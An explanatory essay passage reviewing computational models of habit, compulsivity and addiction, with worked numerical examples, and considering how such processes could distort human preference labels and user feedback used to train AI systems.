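Many of these symptoms occur together, so Gillan and colleagues looked for groups of related answers among 209 questionnaire items. They found three, which they named "anxious-depression", "social withdrawal", and "compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought". Model-based learning was 17% lower for each standard deviation increase in the compulsive factor. The other two factors had no significant relationship with model-based learning when tested separately. The compulsive factor's relationship held across the normal range of scores, so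 it did not depend on a few very ill people.

More recent data support the result. In *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with 4,990 participants, including Gillan's 1,413. The compulsive factor predicted less planning in every dataset. They also tried thousands of other ways of grouping the symptoms, and none predicted planning appreciably better.

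### A small effect for any one person

The relationship between compulsivity and planning is reliable across large groups but is of little use for predicting an individual's planning. Fox and colleagues report a Cohen's f² of 0.014, below the 0.02 threshold under which they class effects as very small. Compulsivity therefore accounts for roughly 1.4% of the variation in planning that remains after accounting for age, gender and education or IQ. When Gillan and colleagues predicted each person's planning directly from the questionnaire answers, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at only 0.11.

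In the worked trial, someone with w = 0.5 repeats the choice after a rewarded rare flight with probability 0.593. Reducing the influence of planning by 17%, with the influence of cached values unchanged, raises that probability to 0.603. A difference of one standard deviation in compulsivity thus changes about one choice in a hundred, even on the kind of trial designed to reveal it.

The difference between patients and volunteers is larger but still modest. In the enlarged obsessive-compulsive sample, w averaged 0.22 for patients and 0.33 for volunteers, which implies repetition probabilities of 0.70 and 0.66 if the other settings stay the same. Individual values of w varied widely in both groups. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient would have a lower w than a randomly chosen volunteer only about 63% of the time.

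A compulsivity questionnaire would therefore be nearly useless for finding habitual raters. A developer would have to estimate w from each rater's choices, which is itself difficult.

### Planners with the wrong picture of the task

If a planner who understood the task correctly would not make a certain choice, the hybrid model attributes that choice to cached values. But people can also make such a choice by planning with an incorrect understanding of the task. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that this explains much of the apparent evidence for model-free learning.

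*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how a study of habits using a two-step task produced results that neither model-based nor model-free learning could explain. The researchers suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects in a physical system. The new instructions removed all evidence of model-free learning. The researchers then used simulations to show that a planner with a mistaken model can look like a mixture of planning and cached values, and they found signs of such mistakes in other researchers' published data.

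This can happen with the spaceships if a pure planner gives the last flight too much weight. After ship A goes to the yellow planet, the planner puts the chance that it will go there again at 65%, halfway between the true 30% and certainty, and assumes that ship B has a 35% chance of going there. In the earlier example, the planner then values ship A at 0.6625 and ship B at 0.5875, and repeats the choice with probability 0.59, the same probability that the hybrid model predicts for w = 0.5.

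Both also have the same probability, 0.71, after a rewarded common flight. An analyst who saw only rewarded trials would conclude that cached values had half the influence on this person's choices, even though they had none. Unrewarded trials could distinguish the two, but only if the analyst had included this particular mistake among the models to compare.

Feher da Silva and Hare had already shown, in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), that the usual signs of planning depend on the design of the experiment. They simulated people with no ability to plan and fixed the chance of reward at 80% on one planet and 20% on the other. The simulated people still showed the pattern normally taken as evidence of planning. The ship that usually reached the better planet had built up a high cached value, so they tended to choose it again even after an unrewarded rare flight. Rewards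 in annotation are probably no better balanced, so the simple test based on the previous trial could mislead there too.

Some evidence supports cached values against a different objection, that people who look model-free may be planning whole sequences of actions. A person may choose a sequence such as "left, then right" in advance and carry it out without paying attention to what happens in between. The reward then strengthens the entire sequence regardless of which planet came up, which can make the person look model-free. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with amounts from −5 to 5. Their simulations showed that planned sequences would not produce the model-free pattern with these rewards. In two experiments, people still showed that pattern, and they also used action sequences. However, the change in rewards doesn't rule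 out a planner who has misunderstood how the first step works.

### Weak plans or strong habits?

Even if cached values are real, a low w does not show that they are unusually strong, because w is planning's share of the total influence and also falls when planning weakens. A researcher can separate weaker planning from stronger caching by multiplying by β, so that βw measures the influence of planning and β(1 − w) measures the influence of cached values. Voon and colleagues did this and found that obsessive-compulsive patients playing for rewards had both weaker planning and stronger caching. In the much larger samples of Gillan and colleagues, compulsive symptoms were related only to planning.

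Treating the cached value as a measure of habit has a more basic problem. Gillan and colleagues point to earlier experiments that gave people both a sequential task like this one and an outcome devaluation test, the standard test for habit. People who planned less were more likely to keep working for a worthless outcome, but model-free scores, which are supposed to represent habit, did not predict who would keep working.

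Much of the recent work on why compulsive people plan less suggests that they have a poorer mental model of the task. People usually slow down after a rare flight, which suggests that they expected the common one. Seow and colleagues tested 192 people and found that those with higher compulsivity scores slowed down less and showed a weaker brain response to the rare flight. The response-time result also held in Gillan's 1,413 participants. Compulsive people also showed weaker signs of mental control when choosing a ship, so a poor model of the task may be only part of the explanation.

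Sirichat Sookud and colleagues studied uncertainty about the task more directly, in a game where players chose between containers of coloured cannonballs (described in Neuroscience News' *Compulsivity is Driven by a Fear of the Unknown*). In samples of 551 and 1,322 people, those with more compulsive traits learned the structure of the game more slowly and remained less certain of it. This uncertainty statistically accounted for the link between their symptoms and their reduced planning. That result is consistent with uncertainty causing the reduced planning, but does not establish that it does.

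If uncertainty matters, w should change during a session. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model in which w changes with the uncertainty of each system's predictions. Uncertain cached values increase the rate a at which control passes to planning, and uncertain plans increase the rate b at which it passes back. If both rates stayed constant, w would settle at a/(a + b). For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, w is 0.75, and raising b to 0.3 lowers w to 0.5. The researchers compared 30 obsessive-compulsive patients with 30 controls and attributed the patients' stronger preference for cached values to greater uncertainty in their plans.

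Habits may still play a role in compulsion. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a recent review, argues that weaker planning may allow people to fall back on habits they already have. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday compulsions, offers some support. For six weeks, 179 people who compulsively checked their phones, binged on food or performed rituals such as cleaning answered questions three times a day. Their compulsions were about three times as strongly associated with urges as with obsessive thoughts, and were more common when their thinking was slower than usual.

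However, when 143 of these people played a version of the two-step task, their planning scores were not associated with how their compulsions rose and fell. *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024), a review of alcohol research, similarly notes that measures of habit and compulsion have not correlated robustly with each other. A hybrid model fitted to a rater's choices might therefore measure how well the rater plans in one task and miss both habit and compulsion.

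### What a rater would cache

To apply the hybrid model to annotation, a developer has to decide which actions have cached values. The text is new in almost every comparison, so these would have to be actions that recur, such as pressing the left button, choosing the longer answer or choosing the one with a bulleted list.

Rewards such as pay or a passed quality check can follow a click, and the developer also has to decide which of them the rater learns from. From any of these, the rater can learn to favour some kinds of answer for reasons unrelated to quality.

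Suppose a company includes some comparisons for which it already has an approved answer, and tells raters whether they chose that answer. The approved answers tend to be long, so a rater passes 80% of these checks when choosing the longer answer and 60% when choosing the shorter. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, the cached values settle near 0.8 and 0.6. A rater with w = 0.5 and β = 5 then compares two answers that seem equally good. The planned values cancel, and the cached values lead the rater to pick the longer answer with probability σ(5 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.62. Under a Boltzmann model, this preference would imply a difference in quality.

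The company then corrects its approved answers, so that both choices pass 60% of the time, and tells the raters. A planner who believes the announcement adjusts at once. The cached value of choosing the longer answer changes only when the rater chooses a longer answer and gets the result of a check. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about seven such results to halve the gap between the cached value and its new correct value. If one comparison in 20 is a check, the rater has to choose the longer answer about 140 times to get those results.

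If every click pays the same, the cached values of all the rater's options eventually become equal and no longer produce a preference. Before then, the option the rater has used more often has the higher value. If the values grow as they did for the rat pressing its lever, 20 clicks on the left button bring its value to 0.88, while five clicks on the right button bring its value to 0.41. The rater would favour the left button at first, but this preference would fade with practice, whereas a habit should strengthen.

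The planned value depends on the rater's goal, which may not be to report honest preferences, so it can differ from the answer's quality, r(A). For example, a rater who wants to be paid and knows that the checks favour long answers may deliberately choose them. The labels would be just as misleading as if the rater had chosen out of habit, even though w would be 1.

Working conditions would probably affect w too. Voon and colleagues found that healthy volunteers planned more for a reward of £5 than for £1. Hare and Feher da Silva found that a clearer explanation of the task made people behave much more like planners. Better pay and clearer guidelines might therefore reduce the influence of cached values more than selecting raters by temperament would.

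Some online workers behave in a simpler way than the hybrid model was built to explain. Gillan and colleagues excluded 131 of the 2,317 people who submitted data because they had pressed the same key in more than 95% of their responses. Including everyone excluded for their play on the task did not change the findings about compulsivity, but a developer who wants to model raters can't exclude such people so easily. Most may have been inattentive. Cached values would not readily explain their behaviour, since the rewards in the task gave them no lasting reason to prefer one key. Many raters also have little from which to learn cached values, because they get no feedback after most of their clicks. If those raters still repeat themselves, a model of habit that depends only on their past actions, and not on the rewards that followed, may fit them better.

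## Second candidate: habit as repetition, without values

A rater who never gets feedback can still settle into a routine. In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a model of habit that could describe such a rater. In their model, taking an action strengthens the habit of taking it, whatever the outcome.

The idea that repetition alone builds habits is more than a century old, and recent evidence from the brain gives it some support. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, point out that habits and goal-directed actions depend on clearly separable brain circuits, while model-free and model-based learning mostly share circuits, mainly those that support goal-directed action. They therefore count both kinds of learning from reward as goal-directed, and treat habit as a separate process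 that involves no values. This view would explain why model-free scores failed to predict who would keep working for a worthless outcome.

### The update rule

Each action a has a habit strength H(a) between 0 and 1. After every choice, all the strengths change:

H(a) ← H(a) + α[1 − H(a)] for the action taken

H(a) ← H(a) + α[0 − H(a)] for every other action

The step size α is between 0 and 1, and the rule contains no reward. If α is 0.01 and the strength starts at zero, the strength reaches 0.18 after the person takes the action 20 times in a row, 0.63 after 100 times and almost 1 after 1,000. If the person takes the action 80% of the time, its strength settles around 0.8. H is therefore a running average of past choices, in which recent choices count most. When α is 1, H records only the last choice, so the repetition bonus in the hybrid model is a special case of this rule.

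What the person wants enters separately, as a goal-directed value V(a). A weight g, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of goals:

support for a = g·V(a) + (1 − g)·H(a)

The two levels of support then go into the usual logistic rule, so that P(A) = σ(β[support for A − support for B]). In Miller and colleagues' simulations, g falls as habits strengthen and rises when goal-directed choices would earn noticeably more than the person is earning overall. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) argues that no separate mechanism is needed to set the balance. In its model, habits and goals both feed into a single decision, which builds up from moment to moment until one option wins.

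Every past choice contributes to the habit strength H, including choices the person made for good reasons. If someone's goals keep favouring the same action, the person also develops a habit of taking it, which can later sustain the action without those goals.

### Reversal and devaluation

Suppose someone has chosen A 1,000 times, so that H(A) is almost 1 and H(B) is 0, and then switches entirely to B. After n more choices, H(A) is 0.99ⁿ and H(B) is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Habit still favours A for about 69 trials, until 0.99ⁿ falls to 0.5 and the two are equal.

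With only 100 choices of A beforehand, the habits would be equal after about 49 trials. Ten times as much practice adds only 20 trials, because H cannot exceed 1. A habit that keeps strengthening over months of work would need a much smaller α. With α = 0.001, reversing a fully formed habit takes about 693 trials.

Real people would rarely switch so cleanly, because the old habit affects their choices. Miller and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between A and B. A produced a reward half the time and B never did, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The agent's goal-directed values soon favoured B, but its habit favoured A until long after the reversal, when the agent had begun to choose B more consistently.

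The same arithmetic explains why long training makes people or animals insensitive to devaluation. Let A be pressing a lever, with a value of 1, and B be resting, with a value of 0.2. Devaluation cuts the value of pressing to 0. If g is 0.5, β is 5 and the animal has always pressed during training, the probabilities of pressing are as follows:

| Training | Before devaluation | After devaluation |
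|---|---|---|
| 20 presses | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 presses | 0.99 | 0.88 |

A model based on cached values can also produce this insensitivity, so the devaluation test alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. They differ if the animal keeps pressing and receives the worthless food. In the cached-value model, each press then lowers the value of pressing. In the repetition model, each press raises H, so the habit weakens only when the animal does something else.

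### Repeating mistakes under load

The most direct evidence for such a process in people comes from an experiment in which learners failed to avoid their own mistakes. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia. Participants saw pictures one at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each. Each block contained two to six different pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times.

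The number of pictures matters because working memory holds only a few items. People can remember which key worked for two or three pictures, but with six they have to rely more on some slower kind of learning, which psychologists had assumed to be model-free.

Collins looked at which mistakes people made. Every picture had two wrong keys, so someone who had learned from the word "incorrect" should choose the wrong key they had already tried less often than the other one. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, people in four of the five datasets that included such blocks showed no sign of avoiding their earlier mistakes. In two datasets, late in learning with many pictures, people tended to repeat whichever mistake they had made more often before. Random responding doesn't explain this, because enough of it to produce the pattern would have made people much less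 accurate than they were.

The standard model, which combines working memory with value learning, predicted that people would still avoid old mistakes at high load. Collins also tried a version in which the value learner ignored "incorrect" feedback altogether. This failed too, because working memory still produced some avoidance with six pictures, so to fit the data the slow process had to push people back towards their mistakes.

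In the best-fitting model, the slow process strengthens the chosen response after "incorrect" as well as after "correct". Suppose the strengths start at one third, the step size is 0.1 and someone presses the same wrong key three times. The key's habit strength rises from 0.33 to 0.40, 0.46 and 0.51, while a value learner would lower its value to 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24. These numbers assume equal step sizes after both kinds of feedback. The fitted model allowed smaller steps after "incorrect", but they still strengthened the chosen response.

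Working memory and habit each produce a probability for every key, and the model averages them:

P(key) = ρ·P(key from memory) + (1 − ρ)·P(key from habit)

The weight ρ falls once the number of pictures exceeds the person's capacity. Someone who can hold three pictures in mind relies on memory half as much with six pictures as with three. Memories also fade from trial to trial, but habit strengths do not. A separate parameter accounts for people's tendency to press the same key twice in a row whichever picture they see, so the habit process captures the tendency to repeat a key for a particular picture.

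This model fitted better than those with value learning in all six datasets with fully reliable feedback. The same kind of model did so again in the seventh, where feedback was misleading on either 8% or 23% of trials, depending on the block. Some value learning could still have taken place, because a model with all three processes could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted no better. The process that Collins calls "habit-like" operated over blocks in which people saw each picture at most 15 times. Without a devaluation test, it is unclear how much this process has in common with a habit built up over weeks.

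### How repetition can look like learning from reward

A process that reinforces mistakes is, on its own, a poor way to learn. Collins simulated an agent that chose 50 times between two options, one rewarded with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. With habit alone, the agent performed at chance, however good the better option was. She then added a simple memory of the last outcome from each option. When memory and habit had equal weight, the habit process came to favour the better option, much as a value learner would.

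Memory steers the agent towards whichever option was just rewarded, so it chooses the better option more often, and the habit copies those choices. Someone who saw only the habit's preferences could easily conclude that it had learned from rewards. Most two-option tasks cannot distinguish a habit that copies choices from one that learns from rewards, because they have only one wrong option. Preference labels also come from two-option choices, and nobody tells the rater which option was correct.

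Collins's rule strengthens the chosen action but, unlike Miller's, leaves the others unchanged, so every action that a person uses regularly eventually approaches a strength of 1. Suppose actions A and B both start at a strength of 0.5, α is 0.1 and someone chooses A 80% of the time. After 50 choices the strengths are about 0.99 and 0.83, but after 200 they are 1.00 and 0.99, so the habit barely favors A. Under Miller's rule they would settle near 0.8 and 0.2. His rule is therefore more suitable for modeling a rater who gives thousands of labels.

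### Repetition with value held constant

In ordinary life, people repeat the things they like, so it is hard to tell whether repetition has any effect of its own. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) separated repetition from liking in a study that trained 220 people over five days. It was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

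In one task, participants chose between two shapes at a time, each worth a fixed number of points. One shape worth five points mostly appeared beside a shape worth three, so participants usually chose it. Another, also worth five, mostly appeared beside a shape worth seven, so they usually passed it over. Participants saw the points for both shapes after every choice, so they could learn the value of the neglected shape too. After 800 training trials, the researchers paired the two five-point shapes for the first time.

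People tended to choose the shape they had chosen more often before. An increase of one standard deviation in past frequency multiplied the odds of choosing a shape by about 1.25, which would raise a 50% chance to 55%. Value had a far larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 9.6 for each standard deviation.

A second task had no rewards. A frame appeared around one of two figures, and participants had half a second to press the matching key. For one pair, the frame marked the same figure in 80% of 600 trials. When participants could later choose freely, they slightly favoured figures they had selected more often, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.039).

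In both tasks, people's ratings of how much they liked an item followed the points it had earned, and how often they had chosen it before made no detectable difference. A Boltzmann model fitted to their choices would nonetheless assign a higher reward to the items they had chosen more often.

Nebe and colleagues got contradictory results when they fitted models to the choices in the first task. In the planned comparison, a model with only value learning did best overall, and a model that added repetition had strong support in just 18 of 213 people. They then tried a version that forced the weights on value and repetition to add up to 10, and it did best for 211 people. This reversal is suspicious because the constrained version looks like a special case of the earlier combined model, which should therefore have fitted at least as well. Dropping one parameter improves the score used for individual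 comparisons by only about seven points, but for most people the difference was more than 20 points. The fitting procedure or the permitted parameter ranges may be responsible, so the direct comparison of equal-value shapes is better evidence than either model comparison.

The participants also completed four established habit tests, including two devaluation tests and a two-step task. Scores from the different tests were almost unrelated. The strongest correlation among the choice-based measures was −0.09, and the repetition score from the first task correlated no more strongly than −0.10 with the model-free weight from the two-step task. This supports the claim that repetition and model-free learning are different. However, scores from the two repetition tasks did not match each other either, and no test's scores tracked self-reported everyday habits. A developer could not use any of these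 tests to identify habitual raters.

### Why human habits are hard to induce

If repetition builds habits, more practice should produce stronger ones. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that tested for this effect and did not find it. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that only the other could still receive shocks. Students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the unnecessary pedal. The other experiments used loud noises, a game with rewards and the snack experiment that had produced the original positive result.

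De Wit and colleagues take this as further evidence that compulsive people who fail a devaluation test have weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success outside the laboratory. They argue that laboratory training is short, concentrated and set in an unfamiliar place, where participants can do little except the task. Their 133 participants used a phone app whenever they liked to search a planet for gold worth real money. On the third day for some and the tenth for others, a message announced that the warehouse was full, so any more gold collected that day would be worthless, though each visit still had a small cost.

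People with short training cut their visits to about 12% of the previous day's level, according to the fitted model. The two groups with longer training cut theirs to 23% and 28%. So practice made people less sensitive to devaluation, although most still responded strongly to it. The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers had to replace their planned statistical model because it did not suit the data, and the score they had designed to measure individual habit showed no difference between short and long training. A further analysis suggested that longer training had produced a habitual subgroup while everyone else stayed goal-directed.

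Another success depended on measuring people's responses before they had time to think. Oh and Collins, in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (2025), taught students which keys to press at different places in a maze. After 200 or 600 practice trials, the students learned a second version of the maze in which two of the keys had swapped roles. In a final test that mixed the two versions, students with more practice showed a stronger bias towards the old keys. The difference was clear between half a second and one second after the choice appeared, but had disappeared by two and a half seconds.

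That experiment does not specifically support habit without values. Oh and Collins modelled the slips as a mixture of values learned in the two versions of the maze, and they suggest that habits may be well-practised policies that people use to pursue a goal. They also excluded 70 of the 143 students who remained after an initial screening, mostly for signs of inattention or shortcuts. This may have removed some of the people most like a careless rater.

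A clear enough change in value can eliminate some automatic responses. In *Motivational control of habits*, Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) trained 41 people to associate symbols and buttons with fictitious currencies. Seeing a symbol then made people favour the button that earned the same currency. This effect disappeared when the experimenters announced that the currency was worthless. But participants had never practised pressing the buttons in response to the symbols, so a model based on repetition would predict little habit.

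### Why repetition suits labelling

Raters give the same few responses thousands of times, and H can grow without the feedback that a cached value would need. Many people also annotate over weeks, in familiar surroundings and alongside other activities, which resembles the conditions that worked for Gera and colleagues.

A bias disappears at different speeds under the two accounts. In the earlier example of a company that had rewarded long answers, a cached preference took about 140 further choices of the longer answer to lose half its strength, because feedback was rare. Under the repetition rule with α = 0.01, the gap between H(longer) and H(shorter) halves in about 69 comparisons, without any feedback, if the rater starts to choose long and short answers equally often. The rater does have to change behaviour for the bias to fade this way.

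If habit has enough influence, that change may never happen. Suppose a rater with β = 5 and g = 0.5 sees only pairs of equally good answers, and let d be the gap H(longer) − H(shorter). The rater picks the longer answer with probability σ(2.5d). At d = 0.1, the rater picks the longer answer 56% of the time and the shorter one 44%, a difference of 0.12. Since d is a running average of this difference, it rises from 0.10 towards 0.12, which makes the rater even more likely to pick longer answers. It eventually settles near 0.71, where the rater picks the longer answer about 86% of the time. Fitting a Boltzmann model with β = 1 to those choices would rate longer answers 1.8 points better.

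Such a habit sustains itself when β(1 − g) is greater than 2. Below that threshold the gap shrinks, because each choice leans less towards the longer answer than the last hundred or so did. Real differences in quality raise the threshold, since they pull some of the rater's choices away from the habit.

Without a common cause, different raters could settle into opposite habits, which would partly cancel out in a large dataset. Shared instructions could give them all the same habit. If early guidelines favoured detailed answers and raters followed them carefully for a few hundred comparisons, many could keep favouring detailed answers after the guidelines changed.

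Several findings also suggest that the effect would be weak. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds over each pair, by which time the slips that Oh and Collins observed had faded. The preference that Nebe and colleagues found was small even though people had less than a second to choose. The reliable crowdworkers in Mathur and colleagues' two-way tasks tended to alternate between answers, which the model can reproduce only if habit has a negative weight. Load may matter more than time, however. A rater comparing two long answers against pages of guidelines has a lot to keep in mind, as Collins's participants did with six pictures, although remembering rules for reading a text is a different demand from remembering keys.

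As with cached values, the developer still has to choose which recurring feature of the work to track. If the model tracks position but the rater's habit concerns length, H will look weak no matter how habitual the rater is.

The model also cannot explain why someone becomes compulsive about one action and not about another they have repeated just as often, because habit strength (H) grows by the same rule whether an action brings relief, pleasure or nothing. Researchers who model addiction try to explain that difference by giving rewards a larger role.

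## Third candidate: models of addiction

David Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), one of the most influential models of addiction, makes a single change to the standard theory of model-free learning.

### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Ordinary model-free learning stops once the stored value of an action matches the reward that follows it, because the prediction error is then zero. Dopamine neurons behave similarly. They fire when a reward is unexpected and stop responding to the reward once a cue reliably predicts it.

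Cocaine and many other drugs raise dopamine chemically, however well the user predicted their effect. Redish represented this as a surge, D, that no prediction can cancel. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the prediction error becomes

δ = max(R − V + D, D)

Here R is the drug's ordinary reward and V is the stored value of taking it. The error never falls below D, so V rises with every use.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, the surge D is 0.25, and a drug and a meal each have an ordinary reward of 1. The meal's value eventually settles at 1. The drug's value rises by at least 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 with each use, passing 1 on the eighth use and reaching about 5.6 after 100. Redish's simulations used a surge of 0.025, so the drug's value took longer to exceed the meal's.

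The simulated agent chooses between actions in proportion to their values. In this example, its probability of choosing the drug depends on both past use and the alternative:

| Past use | Alternative worth 1 | Alternative worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 uses | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 100 uses | 0.85 | 0.65 |

A better alternative still draws the agent away from the drug, but proportionally less after long use. Redish suggests this may explain why programmes that give people vouchers for staying off drugs succeed only partly.

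Redish considered unlimited growth "highly unlikely" in a real brain. He also simulated a version in which each use weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%, which produced similar behaviour with finite values. In the example above, the surges would then add at most 5 units in total, however long the person used the drug.

### Tests in animals

If a light already predicts food, a rat learns little about a tone that experimenters later add to the light, because the food no longer causes a prediction error. This effect is called blocking. In Redish's model, a drug always causes a prediction error, so a rat that receives a drug instead of food should learn about the tone too.

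*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes tests of the prediction. In the first, rats showed normal blocking with cocaine. In another experiment, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. One lever was then removed, and the dose from the other was reduced. Under the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose causes a surge, but the results did not fit this prediction.

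The model also implies that punishment never works. If a shock worth −10 immediately follows the drug, the formula still gives an error of 0.25, so the drug's value rises. In experiments, however, animals became insensitive to punishment only after prolonged drug use.

Redish replies to the first two results that most animals and people who take drugs never lose control of their use, so an average can hide the few who do. A later experiment with nicotine supports this. Most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to it showed normal blocking only with food. The model may therefore describe a minority of drug users.

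More recent evidence challenges the idea that drug cues come to excite dopamine neurons more strongly than cues for other rewards. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, taught rats that one tone predicted sugar water and another predicted an infusion of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. The 21 dopamine neurons they recorded responded about equally to the two tones, although the rats would work harder for the drug than for the sugar.

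Neurons in the opioid-exposed rats responded more strongly to the sugar tone, and even to a tone that predicted nothing, than neurons in rats that had never received opioids. Repeated opioid use may therefore strengthen responses to cues in general. Redish built his model around cocaine but expected the same mechanism to apply to opioids.

### Two ways to repair the model

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) keeps the surge but lets learning stop. In its model, the brain represents a course of action at several levels, from an abstract plan, such as making tea, down to individual movements. Each level stores its own value for the action and learns partly from the level above. The drug adds D at each step down, so each level's value settles D higher than the value at the level above.

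In one of their simulations, an animal first received a reward of 10, and later a punishment of 16 as well, for a combined value of −6. Suppose there are five levels, D is 2 and the top level has learned the correct value. The values from top to bottom are then −6, −4, −2, 0 and 2. The drug has a negative value at the top, abstract level but still has a positive value at the bottom level, which controls well-practised movements. With food there is no surge, so every level settles at −6 and the animal stops.

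This structure accounts for blocking and the effect of early punishment. The values eventually settle, so the prediction error disappears and the animal learns nothing about an added cue. The abstract levels learn fastest and control behaviour at first, so early punishment stops the animal before its lower levels have formed a strong preference. With practice, control passes to the lower levels, where the drug's value may stay positive despite punishment.

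The model also matches the order in which dopamine responses to a cocaine cue appear in two regions of the rat brain. But Keramati and Gutkin's results are simulations, and they still rely on a drug that acts directly on dopamine.

Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, produced a lasting prediction error without a drug. They simulated a person who regularly takes ten steps towards a reward, such as leaving work, catching a train and ordering a beer. A full successor representation would record how soon each step leads to every later one. The reduced version records only how close each step is to the beer, and the person estimates its value as

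V = w × closeness

Closeness is 1 at the beer and falls by 3% for each step away. The person formed this scale when they always went straight to the pub, and they cannot revise it.

The person then tries to resist, and at each step before the last has a 75% chance of staying put. Each delay is slightly disappointing and lowers w. When the person finally gets the beer, it is better than the lowered estimate predicted, and this positive error raises w again. The two effects eventually balance, but the equations still give an error of about 0.4 at the beer every time, for a reward of 1. An ordinary learner would revise the value of each step separately, and the error at the beer would stay at zero.

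The same mechanism could apply to gambling, gaming, or a chatbot that someone is trying to use less. But Shimomura and colleagues assumed the rigid representation and did not show that people with addictions have one. The lasting error also appears only once the person resists, so it can't explain how the routine began.

### Wanting, liking and cues

An action can have a high value in these models without giving any pleasure. In their review *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but their facial expressions showed normal liking when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths.

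The same review describes cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. They said both buttons delivered a placebo, but pressed the cocaine button more often. If people's choices can show a consistent preference they don't know they have, asking them what they prefer may not reveal it.

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system of vulnerable people more sensitive to drug cues, sometimes for years. They doubt that habit can explain addiction, because addicted people often have to find money and a supplier in new ways each day.

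This difference matters for preference labels because a habit of pressing a button or choosing long answers needs something that recurs, whereas wanting can guide new actions towards the same outcome. Someone who craves reassurance from a chatbot could write a new prompt every time and still favour the reassuring answer.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2004) describe a related process in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*. They propose that drug use by people with addictions is often a mistake. Past use makes people sensitive to cues, which can put them in a "hot" state where they take the drug regardless of what they prefer. People know this about themselves and may try to avoid the cues.

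A simplified version of this idea is

P(use) = h + (1 − h) × P(use when calm)

where h is the probability that a cue triggers the hot state. Suppose someone would open an app on 20% of occasions when calm, and a notification triggers the hot state 30% of the time. The person then opens the app on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of occasions. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 would overestimate the value of opening the app by about 1.15. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random errors would not correct this, because their errors are equally likely to favour either option, while the hot state always favours opening the app.

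In *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, Manu (2025) argues that models based on prediction errors leave out much of what addiction means to people. Some take drugs to cope with distress or to belong to a group, and many recover without treatment, which would be hard to explain if they had no control. Rats that have used drugs heavily often choose the company of another rat over the drug.

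The review overstates its case in places. In Redish's model, for example, a good enough alternative can compete with the drug. But Manu is right that we can learn little about a person's reasons from the stored values. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening because they are lonely may be making a considered choice given their alternatives, and a researcher whose model omits those alternatives could mistake that choice for compulsion.

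### Paid annotators and product users

These models fit paid annotators poorly. An annotator usually earns the same for choosing either answer, and neither choice brings anything like a surge of dopamine. An annotator who felt compelled to keep labelling would mainly produce more labels and would have no obvious reason to favour one kind of answer. Gillan and colleagues found that compulsive traits among online workers were associated with weaker planning, but this is not evidence that anyone labels compulsively.

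Models of addiction more plausibly apply to people who use a product for themselves. They decide when to return, and its answers may comfort, entertain or frustrate them. If a developer treats their clicks, thumbs-up ratings and return visits as feedback, the product also influences the choices it learns from. A version that brings people back more often produces more of what the developer counts as success.

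Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even when a platform wants only to make its users happy. In their model, a user reads or watches one item after another. A thoughtful side of the user wants a certain number of items, and an impulsive side sometimes goes on to the next one automatically. If the thoughtful side wants u items on average, and each item has a probability p of triggering the impulsive side, then

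average session length = u + p/(1 − p)

The second term is the number of unwanted items. Suppose every wanted item is worth 2 to the user, unwanted items are worth nothing, and the time spent on any item costs 1. The results for three versions of the platform are as follows:

| Version | Wanted items (u) | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| More compelling | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
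| More useful | 18 | 0.5 | 19 | 17 |

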